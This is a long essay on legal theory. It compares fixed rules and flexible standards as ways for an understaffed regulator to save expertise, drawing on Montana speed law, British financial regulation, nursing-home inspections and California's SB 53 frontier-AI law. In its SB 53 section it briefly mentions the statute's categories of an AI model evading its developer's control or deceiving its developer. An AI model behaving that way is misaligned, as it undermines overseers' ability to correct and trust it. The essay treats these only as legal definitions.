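# Fixed rules and flexible standards as ways to save regulatory expertise, with AI thresholds as the test case

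## What rules and standards are, and where each uses expertise

A legislature that wants people to drive at safe speeds can ban driving above 75 miles an hour, or it can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Legal theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard. The same choice arises across regulation, from water pollution to banking. It matters most to an agency with few experts, because rules and standards require expertise at different times and from different people. Legislators trying to regulate the most powerful AI systems have also had to choose between them.

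*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), distinguishes the two by when the content of the law is settled. With a rule, the lawmaker settles it before anyone acts, and applying the rule means checking a fact, such as whether a car was going faster than 75. With a standard, a court or an official settles it afterwards, when judging the case, for example by deciding whether 85 was too fast on that road that morning. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses the example of water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

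Montana used a speed standard in the mid-1990s, when it had no numerical daytime limit for cars. Its "basic rule" (a standard, despite the name) required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes one motorist's case under this standard. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but also narrow, with no shoulders, some hills and curves, and occasional frost heaves. The patrolman ticketed him, and two successive juries convicted him.

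The court reversed the conviction and struck down the speed provision as too vague for a criminal offence. The patrolman had thought 85 unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Asked the same thing at oral argument, the state's Attorney General said, "I cannot give you a number that would have been reasonable and prudent". Truck News, in *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, reported that the vote was 4–3 and that the Attorney General would ask the legislature for fixed limits. *Speed restrictions* (Montana Code Annotated, 1999) set them at 75 miles an hour on interstates outside the larger urban areas, and at 70 by day and 65 by night on other public highways. One close vote about a criminal penalty is weak evidence against standards in general, and courts routinely apply "reasonable care" in negligence suits. But the case does show that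 drivers may not know what speed is legal when nobody has settled the law's content in advance.

How much people know in advance about what a law requires is a matter of degree, and the law's wording does not determine it. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows a court will follow a particular government study on dangerous chemicals, a bare ban on "hazardous substances" works almost like a list. Montana's 190 or so road officers had no such guidance. If the patrol had published a table of speeds by road and weather, and officers and courts had followed it, the same statutory words would have worked much like a rule. Precedent has a similar effect, because a court that announces how it will treat a type of case from now on turns part of a standard into a rule. The verdicts against Stanko did not do this, since the next driver could not learn from them what speed the jurors would have accepted.

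### Detail is a separate matter

Kaplow separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how finely the law distinguishes between cases, which he calls its precision. Rules and standards can therefore each be simple or complex. A single speed limit for every road in the country would be a simple rule, while a tax code or a scheme that fixes the permitted routes for trucks carrying hazardous cargo is a complex one. The lawmaker has decided everything beforehand in all three, but a clerk could apply only the speed limit without training. Complexity also affects people unequally. Most drivers never carry hazardous cargo and can ignore the routing scheme, while a haulier who carries it every week has good reason to learn the details.

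Standards vary in the same way. A judge applying "reasonable speed" could in principle hear evidence on everything that bears on safety, but Kaplow argues that expecting this assumes judges have almost unlimited time. Nobody commissions many expert studies for an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum. A tax code draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a given person ought to pay. Stanko's case fits the argument well. The statute listed brakes and vehicle weight among the factors, but the patrolman apparently checked neither, though he did inspect the tires. The inquiry rested mainly on a speedometer reading and his impression of the road.

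A regulator who adopts a standard therefore allows expert judgment but cannot count on it. Whether a case gets expert judgment depends on who decides it and how much time and money they have.

### What regulators mean by "principles"

A second confusion comes from the term "principles-based regulation", which the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, promoted in the 2000s. Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, explain that "principle" had two meanings. It meant a broad command that used evaluative terms such as "fair" or "suitable". It also meant a provision of the highest rank, since the FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses stood at the top of its rulebook and the other provisions followed from them.

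They compare three ways to protect a customer who places an order. A bright-line rule, which depends on a single measurable fact, would require the firm to carry out every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. A principle would require it to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. A detailed rule would keep the one-day deadline but define "customer", "order" and "business day" and list the exceptions. In Kaplow's terms, the principle is a standard, and the other two are rules of different complexity.

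Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, notes that the FSA's rulebook still ran to several thousand pages, and argues that principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas. The principles also became less open than they looked. The FSA used discussion papers, speeches and examples of good and bad practice, backed by the threat of enforcement, to change how firms designed their products without writing a new rule. By Kaplow's test, such guidance makes a principle more like a rule, to the extent that firms can predict from it what the regulator will accept.

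Legal theorists have yet another usage. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a guide for law students, distinguishes a standard, which gives the judge a complete set of considerations, from a principle, which gives some that the judge must weigh and leaves room for others. The label makes little difference to the question of expertise, because under either one "treat customers fairly" leaves somebody to decide later what fairness required.

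### Where the knowledge is spent

Whether a legislature picks a rule or a standard, somebody has to know what speed is too fast. That knowledge can be used when officials write the law, when the people bound by it work out what it requires of them (often by paying an adviser), and when an officer, agency or court judges a case.

With a posted speed limit, most of the work comes at the start. Working out a safe speed for a stretch of road means calculating sight distances and stopping distances, and the Montana Supreme Court observed that highway department engineers normally do this before the signs go up. After that, the driver reads a number, and the officer needs only a way to measure speed. Montana's standard required no engineering beforehand, so each driver had to make the calculation for his own car, an officer following him had to repeat it, and a jury had to make it again months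 later. The court thought neither the average motorist nor the police were suited to the task. The question still required the same engineering knowledge, but the state had asked people without it to answer.

The same shift occurs with pollutants. An agency must study substances before it can publish a list of hazardous ones. With a standard, it can postpone the studies, and it may never need to study a substance that nobody releases. In Kaplow's account, which approach costs less overall depends largely on how often the regulated conduct occurs.

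Regulators can easily overlook the cost of advice, the middle point, because it does not appear in their budgets. An open command still requires firms to have people who can interpret it. Black reports research suggesting that compliance systems were the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls, which made it doubtful that they could support the judgment the FSA wanted to hand over. She also describes firms that, unsure what enforcers would accept, behaved conservatively and made little use of the freedom that principles were meant to give them.

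### One statute, both forms

Most statutes combine rules and standards, because the legislature can choose either form for each part. The trigger is the condition that brings a company or product under the law, the duty is what the company must then do, and the test for breach is how an official decides whether it has failed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mixes rules and standards in all three. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

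A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Developers train such a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. People often confuse a count of FLOPs with FLOPS, the number of operations a chip performs per second. A developer who knows how many chips it will use, and for how long, can estimate the total number of operations before training begins.

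In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks, such as the steps in making a dangerous pathogen, and judge how useful its answers would be to someone attempting them. They need a working model and enough knowledge of biology to judge the answers.

The trigger in SB 53 is mostly a rule. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Some of the wording is open, since a "foundation model" must be trained on a "broad" data set and be adaptable to a "wide range" of tasks, but the compute threshold will probably settle nearly every case.

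The central duty is much more open. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that its model will contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Despite the figures, applying this definition takes judgment, because the developer must assess the risk of a harm that has not happened. The legislature also left the developer to define its own capability thresholds. The Act names ten topics for the framework to address but sets no minimum level of safety.

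Once the framework is public, the developer has to follow it, so the developer in effect writes some of its own rules. Black and colleagues described a similar arrangement in the FSA's provisions on conflicts of interest, which left firms to write their own internal policies. The firm supplies the expertise, and an official can check whether the firm followed its document without being able to judge whether the document was any good.

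Under the Act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A clerk can check whether the developer met the deadline, but may be less able to decide whether there was an incident at all, since one type is a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Reasonableness is a flexible standard, like the one Montana applied to drivers.

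### Proxies and their two errors

California's legislators were concerned about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. To pick out the models that might pose these risks, they used training compute, the amount of arithmetic done to train a model, as a proxy for dangerous capability. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the risk a law targets, as speed does for dangerous driving.

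The Act's criteria for reviewing its definition of a frontier model show what makes a proxy convenient. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two. But all three concern ease of measurement, and a quantity that is easy to measure can be a poor guide to danger. The review's stated goal is to keep the definition applying to models at the frontier of development, and being at the frontier is itself only a rough indication that a model is dangerous.

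Any proxy can be over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. Under the limits that Montana adopted in 1999, a careful driver doing 85 on an empty, dry interstate breaks the law, while a driver doing 70 on the same road in freezing fog is within the limit. The second driver may still be guilty of careless or reckless driving, offences that the court in Stanko's case left standing. A compute threshold would be over-inclusive if it caught an enormous model with no dangerous abilities, and under-inclusive if it missed a smaller one that could help someone make a weapon.

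Black and colleagues hold that every rule errs in one or both of these ways, so a rule-maker can only reduce the errors and decide which kind to tolerate. Their one-day deadline for orders of under 10,000 securities is over-inclusive, because some customers would do better if the firm took longer. Firms can also easily evade it by combining small orders until they pass the limit. Order size may also be a bad way to identify the customers who need protection, and moving the limit to 5,000 or 20,000 would not fix that.

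A rule's errors can also change while its text stays the same, because roads, cars and computers change. Revising the number then takes a new decision by someone with the authority to make it. Montana's interstate speed limit outside urban areas was 75 miles an hour in 1999 and is 80 in Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023). California's legislators foresaw a similar need when they passed SB 53. They acknowledged in the Act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

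## When a fixed rule saves expertise, and when it only moves the cost

A precise rule takes an agency more expert work to write than a standard does, but less to apply. Whether the rule saves expertise overall depends largely on how many cases come up before it needs rewriting. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, were early in treating lawmaking as this kind of economic problem. Kaplow also counts what people spend working out what the law requires. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, calls the public cost of rules front-loaded and that of standards back-loaded.

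### The break-even number of cases

Suppose that an agency needs 600 expert-days to write a rule and 60 to write a standard. Once the law is in force, a case takes 1 day under the rule and 31 under the standard. (The figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.) The rule costs 540 days more to write and saves 30 days on each case, so it pays for itself after 540 ÷ 30 = 18 cases. In symbols:

N* = (D_R − D_S) ÷ (C_S − C_R)

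D is the number of days spent on drafting, C is the number spent on each case, and the subscripts stand for rule and standard. At 18 cases both forms take 618 days. At five cases the rule takes 605 days and the standard 215, so the rule wastes expertise. At a hundred cases the rule takes 700 days and the standard 3,160.

Only the differences matter in this formula. A rule that takes 600 days to write would make up that time by the second case if each case under the standard took 300 days, as a dispute over whether a model can help build a weapon conceivably might.

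High case numbers help explain why people who study American government have often wanted agencies to be more precise. In the first half of the 1970s, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to state its policies as rules as far as it could. It made similar recommendations to the immigration service, the Parole Commission, the Labor Department and the banking agencies. Some of these agencies decide the same kinds of cases over and over, such as immigrants' applications to change status or prisoners' applications for parole.

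The work per case under a standard can fall over time, however, because precedent can turn part of the standard into a rule. In Korobkin's example, once a court has held that an apartment without heat is not "habitable", later courts need only check whether there was heat. Suppose that cases under the agency's standard take 31 days each for the first ten and 11 days each after that, because the early decisions settle the common questions. A rule then breaks even at 34 cases instead of 18. An agency that publishes its reasoning and sticks to it can therefore get some of the savings of a rule without writing one, but it must have experts available to decide the early cases when they arrive.

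### Adding the cost of wrong decisions

A cheap decision may be a bad one. To include this, let E be the average loss from errors in each case, converted into expert-days at whatever an expert-day costs. The saving per case then shrinks by the amount by which the rule's errors are worse than the standard's:

N* = (D_R − D_S) ÷ [(C_S − C_R) − (E_R − E_S)]

If the rule's mistakes do 20 days' worth more harm per case than the standard's, the break-even point rises from 18 cases to 54. If they do 30 days' worth more, the rule never breaks even, however many cases there are. If officials apply the standard so poorly that its mistakes do 15 days' worth more harm per case than the rule's, the rule breaks even after 12 cases.

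Korobkin doubts that real adjudicators achieve the standard's theoretical advantage, which is that someone who sees all the facts can draw the line in the right place each time. Part of his evidence is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know that something happened to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Psychologists have found that even trained and experienced decision-makers have trouble avoiding it. An official who judges after an accident whether a firm's precautions were reasonable will therefore tend to be too harsh. Applying a rule involves much less of this bias, since the official only checks whether some fact was present. The bias should also matter less when the official reviews a safety plan before anything has gone wrong, which is a reason to ask for such plans early.

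Economists usually expect a vague standard to make cautious people stay well inside its boundary, and so give up some harmless activity. Korobkin points to an opposing effect, the self-serving bias, which is the habit of reading ambiguous facts in one's own favour. In one set of experiments, people read the same description of a lawsuit and thought it favoured whichever side they had to play. Drivers with this bias will think their own speed reasonable. Both sides of a dispute will also expect to win, so more disputes will reach court, which further raises the total cost of the standard.

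Rules have a different problem. If the law bans noise above 100 decibels at night, a selfish neighbour can play music at 99 with the window open. Korobkin adds that the limit may also change how considerate people behave, because they come to regard 99 decibels as considerate. Developers could likewise take being under a compute threshold as a sign that their model needs no special care. That is conjecture, and Korobkin offers no measurements even for neighbours. He concludes that the psychological effects point both ways and do not justify a general preference for rules or standards. They do make it hard to assume that an official's discretion keeps a standard's errors small.

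### Precise law as a substitute for trained people

The calculation so far has assumed that an agency can always buy more expert-days, but in a country with few trained judges and officials it often cannot. Hans-Bernd Schäfer, a German scholar of law and economics, put the implication in the title of a 2002 working paper, *Rule Based Legal Systems as a Substitute for Human Capital*.

Schäfer (2018), in *Towards Precise Norms for Land Acquisition in Developing Countries*, applies the argument for precise rules to governments that take private land for railways, ports and factories. If the law allows the state to take land for "economic development", a judge who reviews the decision has to weigh competing interests and may need to follow a cost-benefit analysis. Many judges in poor countries have no training in this. Schäfer would have a country's few well-trained people draft and amend precise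 laws, including a clear definition of the purposes for which the state may take land. Less experienced officials and judges could then apply those laws with fewer mistakes.

He also argues that taxpayers pay for drafting a law, while the parties pay most of the cost of litigation, including lawyers and expert witnesses. A vague law therefore saves the state money at the expense of the small farmer who wants to challenge it, and many farmers will give up. He adds that a precise law makes corruption easier to see, because a journalist can tell when a judge has ignored a clear rule but will find it much harder to show that a judge has dishonestly balanced a set of interests.

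Richard Posner, Ehrlich's co-author in 1974 and by then an American federal judge, made a related argument about courts in *Creating a Legal Framework for Economic Development* (1998). He compares a modest investment in better rules with a large investment in better judges. Highly educated people are scarce in a poor country, and those who become judges or advocates cannot do other work. Paying judges far more than other officials could also push up salaries across the civil service. He therefore recommends starting with rules, and notes that a poor country can also save on drafting by adapting a foreign code.

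Neither Posner nor Schäfer thinks rules are a complete answer. Posner calls the accuracy of rules "a little illusory", because they never quite fit the facts, and prefers them only where judges could not handle anything subtler. He also thinks lay jurors may find an intuitive standard such as due care easier to apply than an arbitrary-looking rule. Russia had several modern codes when he wrote, but it seemed to him that people there were ignoring them. Schäfer (2019), in *Rules versus Standards in Developing Countries*, would gradually replace rigid rules with more flexible standards as a country develops. Both argue mainly from costs, with little measurement. Schäfer reports that statistics on land takings hardly exist, so he infers from population and income growth that poor countries have more takings.

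### The same argument for an AI regulator

A government agency that has to oversee advanced AI with a handful of technical staff resembles Schäfer's courts in some ways. His argument would run as follows:

1. The agency has few experts and cannot easily get more.
2. It has to decide many cases, and the cases are alike.
3. Experts can put what they know into the text of a rule, so that clerks can apply it without them.
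4. The line that they draw stays valid long enough to repay the cost of drawing it.

If all of this is true, the agency should use its experts to write precise rules. Each premise could fail separately, and some are weaker for AI than for land.

### Where the experts are

In Schäfer's account the whole country is short of trained people. With AI, the agency is short of experts, but many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. This makes a standard more attractive to the agency than it would be to a poor country's courts, because the agency can require each developer to assess its own risks and explain its precautions, as California does in SB 53, and have the developer's staff do most of the work.

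Asking firms to document their own compliance may save the agency a great deal of expert time without saving expertise overall. The earlier rule takes 600 expert-days to write and 1 per case. Suppose the agency instead uses a standard, and in each case the firm spends 40 days documenting its compliance and the agency spends 5 reading the documents. Over 20 cases, the agency spends 620 days under the rule and 160 under the standard. But the firms spend 800 days under the standard, which brings its total to 960. The agency saves 460 expert-days, while the country as a whole spends 340 more, leaving aside whatever the firms would have spent on obeying the rule.

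Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on who the firms are. Schäfer objects to moving costs onto parties who are poor and may lose their land. SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, who can spare the 40 days. The agency may reasonably care more about its own scarce staff than about the total.

The more serious problem is that the 5 days may not be enough. A developer assessing its own model has both the self-serving bias that Korobkin describes and a financial reason to reach a favorable answer. Somebody at the agency has to know enough to notice when an assessment is skewed. If nobody does, the firms spend their 800 days producing documents that the agency cannot judge.

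Posner's advice on courts suggests another way to handle a shortage of experts. He accepted that rules would not protect people against confiscation by the state, since judges would still need the independence to enforce them. He therefore proposed one small, well-paid court with a narrow jurisdiction, modelled on France's Conseil d'État, which hears cases against the government. A poor country could afford good judges for that court even if it could not afford them everywhere. An AI agency with six cases a year, each taking 31 expert-days, would need 186 expert-days a year, less than one person's full-time work. Hiring that person may be difficult, and real cases may take far longer than 31 days, but the small caseload makes the shortage easier to manage than in a national court system.

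### How many cases there are, and how alike

The same small caseload weakens the case for a rule. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they differ in how they build, test and release them. Korobkin considers standards better suited to rare or varied disputes, since varied disputes would need many different rules. If the agency's cases fell into three kinds that each needed a separate 600-day rule, the break-even point would rise from 18 cases to 58.

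Whether a fixed rule saves expertise also depends on what the agency counts as a case. If six developers each release three covered models a year, the agency makes 18 decisions a year if it reviews every model and 6 if it reviews each company once a year. The people drafting the law choose between these, often without considering how much expertise each option requires.

A statute's trigger also applies to many more cases than its duties do. Every developer that trains a model, including the many nowhere near the frontier, needs to know whether the trigger covers it, while the duties apply only to the few above the line. A university laboratory can check in a few minutes that its training run is below 10^26 operations. If the trigger were "models that pose a serious risk", each developer would have to make some kind of assessment or pay an adviser to make it. The break-even formula therefore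 favours a rule much more strongly for the trigger than for the duties, even within one statute, provided that mistakes about whom the rule covers are not costly.

### Whether a text can hold the expertise

A clerk can apply a rule alone only if its words mean the same thing to the clerk as they did to the experts. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor examined this problem when international organisations were encouraging developing countries to adopt standard financial laws. In *The Standardization of Law and Its Effect on Developing Economies* (2000), written for the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, she observes that very few rules are free-standing, meaning that people can apply them without looking to other legal concepts.

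The rule that a car must stop at an intersection comes close to needing no interpretation. A lower speed limit for wet roads requires somebody to decide how wet is wet, and courts in some countries might require a continuous film of water where others would accept a few drops. "Do not steal" depends on property law. The German criminal code defines stealing as taking an object that belongs to someone else out of another person's possession, so a court still has to decide whether electricity is an object.

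Pistor's examples count against Posner's advice to borrow a foreign code, since a country can copy the text without acquiring the case law and training that give it meaning. Posner partly recognized this problem and wanted local lawyers to adapt the code. Pistor's point applies equally to a small agency that copies another government's AI law. Even to apply a numerical threshold such as 10^26 operations, the agency has to know which operations to count and what makes a system a "foundation model".

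Drafters do not always want to close such gaps. Pistor notes that the experts who develop legal standards may have an incentive to use open-ended terms, because people will then have to consult them again.

How much this weakens the case for rules depends on how often the open terms matter. Suppose four cases in five still take 1 day under the rule, but the fifth raises a disputed term and takes 26. The average rises to 6 days, and the break-even point moves only from 18 cases to 22. If half the cases raised a dispute, the break-even point would be 31 cases. One early ruling on what counts as training might also settle the matter for every developer, so the agency would have to interpret the term only once. A few unclear words therefore do not undo the saving unless companies have a reason to keep contesting them. The agency does need access to an expert after the drafting is over, and a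 plan to concentrate all its experts in the drafting would leave it without one.

### What the firms know and the drafters do not

Experts writing a rule may not know what a precaution will cost the firms. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model this problem in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. In their main example, a regulator must choose between a high and a low capital requirement for banks (capital being the shareholders' funds that absorb a bank's losses). High capital makes the banking system safer. Each bank knows whether its own cost of holding high capital is above or below that public benefit, but the regulator can only estimate how likely each case is and must set one requirement for all banks.

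In one of their numerical cases, the benefit is 0.75, the low cost is 0.1 and the high cost is 1. A regulator that writes a rule before it knows the cost should require high capital if the chance of the low cost exceeds (1 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 28 percent.

With a standard, the regulator tells the banks to take due care, watches what they do, and then sets the requirement. This works better than the rule when there are many small banks that can change course cheaply, because the regulator can tell from their early choices how many have low costs.

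A single large bank can exploit the arrangement. Suppose that moving to high capital late costs an extra 0.7. Once the bank has chosen low capital, forcing it to change would bring a public benefit of 0.75 at a cost of at least 0.8, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't require the change. The bank can foresee this, so it starts low even if it could have started high for 0.1, and the public loses a precaution worth 0.75. If the regulator had announced a high requirement beforehand, the bank would have met it.

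The standard is not always worse, even with one bank. If changing course costs only 0.2, the bank may start high because it fears having to upgrade later. The regulator can then relax the requirement. A bank with high costs will pay 0.2 to avoid a cost of 1, while a bank with low costs will not switch, since it would save only 0.1. Each kind of bank ends up where the regulator would have wanted it, although the regulator never learns which kind it is.

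Frontier AI seems closer to the single large bank than to the many small ones. A developer that has already trained and released a model can argue that going back would be ruinously expensive, and an agency that waits to see what developers do before deciding what is reasonable may end up letting them set the standard. This favours announcing at least some requirements early. Kotowski and colleagues suggest a hybrid, in which a rule first excludes the lowest level of care and a standard then governs the rest.

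Their model is less useful for deciding where to set the line, because it assumes the regulator already knows how much the public gains from the precaution. They admit that this gain is hard to estimate even for bank capital. For a precaution against an AI system helping someone make a weapon, it may be the most uncertain number. They also leave out the cost of gathering information and assume the regulator can correctly interpret what firms do, which an agency without experts may not be able to do.

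### How long the line has to last

The break-even formula counts only the cases that arise while the rule is still a good one. At six cases a year, the rule in the example has to last three years to reach the 18 cases at which it breaks even. Korobkin describes a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year but cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers for leaving it out becomes wrong in the second year. A standard that requires cost-justified precautions stays right, as long as somebody works out what is cost-justified now.

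Keeping a rule up to date also takes experts' time, which the formula has so far left out. If a yearly review like the one in SB 53 took 90 expert-days, it would use up the time saved on three of the six yearly cases. The agency would then save only 90 days a year and would need six years, instead of three, to recover the 540 days it spent on drafting. At three cases a year, it would never recover them.

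An agency could skip the reviews and leave the threshold unchanged. Its records would show a large saving, because clerks would still decide each case in a day. But E_R, the loss from the rule's mistakes, would rise, and nobody would measure it unless the agency had kept an expert to look for those mistakes. Whether an AI threshold can last three years or six depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

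## What nursing homes, banks and auditing show about rules and judgment

An agency that replaces experts with a rule is relying on a clerk with the rule to decide about as well as an expert without it. Deciding well can mean deciding consistently, so that two officials looking at the same case give the same answer, or correctly, so that the answer is true. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) calls these reliability and validity, and gives the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long. Everyone who measures a table with it gets the same wrong length.

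A threshold can also make decisions about AI models more consistent but less accurate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency has to classify 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and that a compute threshold catches six of the ten along with eight harmless ones. Two clerks applying the threshold will agree about all 100 models and be wrong about the same 12. Two experts who judge the models without a threshold, each getting 92 right and making their mistakes independently, will agree on only about 85. An agency that measured only agreement would prefer the clerks, even though the experts are right more often.

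Agreement still matters, because when two officials give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30 cases in 100, they cannot average more than 85 correct answers. High agreement does not prove accuracy, though, because both officials can give the same wrong answer.

### Thirty-one standards against five hundred rules

In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. It had negotiated them with state governments, the industry, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another asked for a "homelike environment". Critics called the standards "motherhood statements". The Braithwaites agreed at the time, and were embarrassed to describe them to American regulators.

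In the United States, by contrast, homes complained that vague standards let inspectors treat them unfairly, consumer groups said nobody could enforce them, and lawyers and scientists wanted tighter wording. So regulators kept splitting broad standards into narrower ones, until by 1986 there were more than 500 at the federal level. A reform that year cut the number to 357, but Congress soon added more. Most inspectors also had to check state rules, which took their total above a thousand.

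To measure consistency in Australia, the researchers sent an extra assessor, an experienced senior nurse, into each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria while the official team of two or three inspectors was there. The assessor and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit. Each side rated the home on all 31 standards as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing ratings. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency, and it rose to 0.96 after the two sides discussed their differences. Even on the "homelike environment" standard, they gave identical ratings in 88 percent of homes before the discussion and 94 percent after.

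Some agreement would occur by chance. If nearly every home passed nearly every standard, two careless inspectors would usually both write "met". But fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the researchers had told their assessors to favour problem homes, where there was more to disagree about. Assessors and teams also agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

The American results, which the Braithwaites collected from earlier research, were much worse. In Wisconsin, federal inspectors revisited 20 homes about a month after state inspectors. The two teams cited 437 different deficiencies, of which only 8 percent appeared on both lists. Spector and colleagues (1987) had a second team inspect 21 Tennessee homes a day after the first. It repeated only a quarter of the first team's citations, though it found twice as many deficiencies overall. Zimmerman and colleagues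 (1985) found more agreement in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams inspected 13 homes at the same time and 58 percent of the deficiencies appeared on both lists.

These percentages are not comparable with 0.93, because two inspectors can give a home the same total while faulting it on different points. A rough conversion can start from the average home in the Australian study, which met 18 standards and fell short on 13. If two assessors each find 13 failures and agree on 88 percent of the 31 standards, they share about 11 of the roughly 15 failures that at least one of them found, or about three-quarters. That is far above Wisconsin's 8 percent but only modestly above the 58 percent from New York and Massachusetts, the only American figure from simultaneous visits. The smaller gap rests on 13 homes.

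The Braithwaites concede that their conclusion "may simply not be true", because every study was small and flawed. They also suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would agree less well than inspectors from the same state. Their observations from following inspectors through 103 inspections in the two countries are probably stronger evidence.

### How a long list of rules restores discretion

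No American inspection team could check 500 rules in one visit, let alone a thousand. Inspectors forgot some rules entirely and cited a few familiar ones again and again. One in the Midwest said she and her colleagues used about a tenth of the state's rules repeatedly and most of them never. What inspectors looked for also depended on their training, so a team with a pharmacist found pharmacy problems and a team with a nurse found nursing problems.

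Inspectors typically decided first that something was wrong and then searched the rulebook for a number to cite it under. One bad practice, such as tying a resident to a chair without good reason, might break rules on restraint, freedom of movement and following doctors' orders. The inspector could cite one or all three. She could choose a rule that the home had broken the year before, which made it a repeat violation, or a minor rule with no real consequences. Each rule was precise, but together they let her decide how severely to treat the home.

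Once the team had found rule numbers for the problems it wanted to report, the leader marked every other rule as met, usually without reading it. In one home the kitchen problems looked so serious that the team put off assessing them until a dietician could come, and meanwhile recorded all the dietary rules as met. Australian teams could not do this so easily, because they discussed each of the 31 standards in turn, wrote down the good and bad points they had seen, and then had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

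With narrow rules, managers also knew what to prepare. One administrator's attitude was "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number.

This evidence counts more against long lists of rules than against precision itself. A compute threshold is a single number, so officials cannot choose among rules when they apply it. The danger of selective enforcement is greater for the duties. If an AI agency added a mandatory model test for each new worry and had six people to check the results, they would soon be choosing which tests to take seriously, probably the ones closest to their own training, as the pharmacists did.

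### What the inspectors had to know

The Australian result does not show that untrained staff can apply broad standards, because many of the inspectors were nurses and 93 percent of the country's directors of nursing, who ran the homes, had taken a course on the standards. When the researchers asked 410 of these directors to rate their own homes, the directors' total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors'. Over many homes and conversations, inspectors and managers had come to share an understanding of what a phrase such as "privacy and dignity" required.

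An AI agency that reviews a handful of developers would have far fewer chances to build that understanding. It would also lack witnesses like nursing home residents, who can tell an inspector whether they feel at home, because nobody can report on a catastrophe that a developer's precautions may or may not prevent. The American evidence doesn't suggest that rules can replace training either. In Tennessee, the first team averaged nearly nine people, including nurses, a social worker, a physiotherapist and a pharmacist, yet the second team repeated only a quarter of its findings. Since these professionals disagreed so often despite detailed rules, there is little reason to think clerks with the same rules would have agreed.

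The Braithwaites acknowledge that Australian inspectors, though highly consistent, missed problems that more thorough checks would have found. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found errors in 10 percent of cases or more. Australian inspectors did not do this on a first visit, so they consistently missed the errors. To check residents' control of their own money, they asked the manager how the system worked and asked residents if they had any complaints. Two inspectors who stop there will agree, but if one went on to audit the accounts and found a theft, their agreement would fall because that inspector had done the job better.

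An agency can also make its ratings more consistent by dropping items that are hard to judge. The Braithwaites mention a British study of 48 residential care homes (Gibbs and Sinclair 1991), in which the reliability of a checklist rose from 0.38 to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the items that inspectors rated consistently. If the dropped items mattered to residents, the shorter list was a worse guide to the homes' quality.

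For an AI regulator, the study's most useful contribution may be its method. An agency could have two reviewers assess a developer's safety framework independently, then compare their assessments. Three or four frameworks would be too few to produce a meaningful coefficient of agreement, but the comparison would show where the reviewers understood the law differently. The second review would also use more of the agency's scarce expert time. The Braithwaites found that researchers had measured inspectors' consistency in hardly any other field, partly because governments fear what defence lawyers would do with the results.

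### Simple and complex measures of a bank's strength

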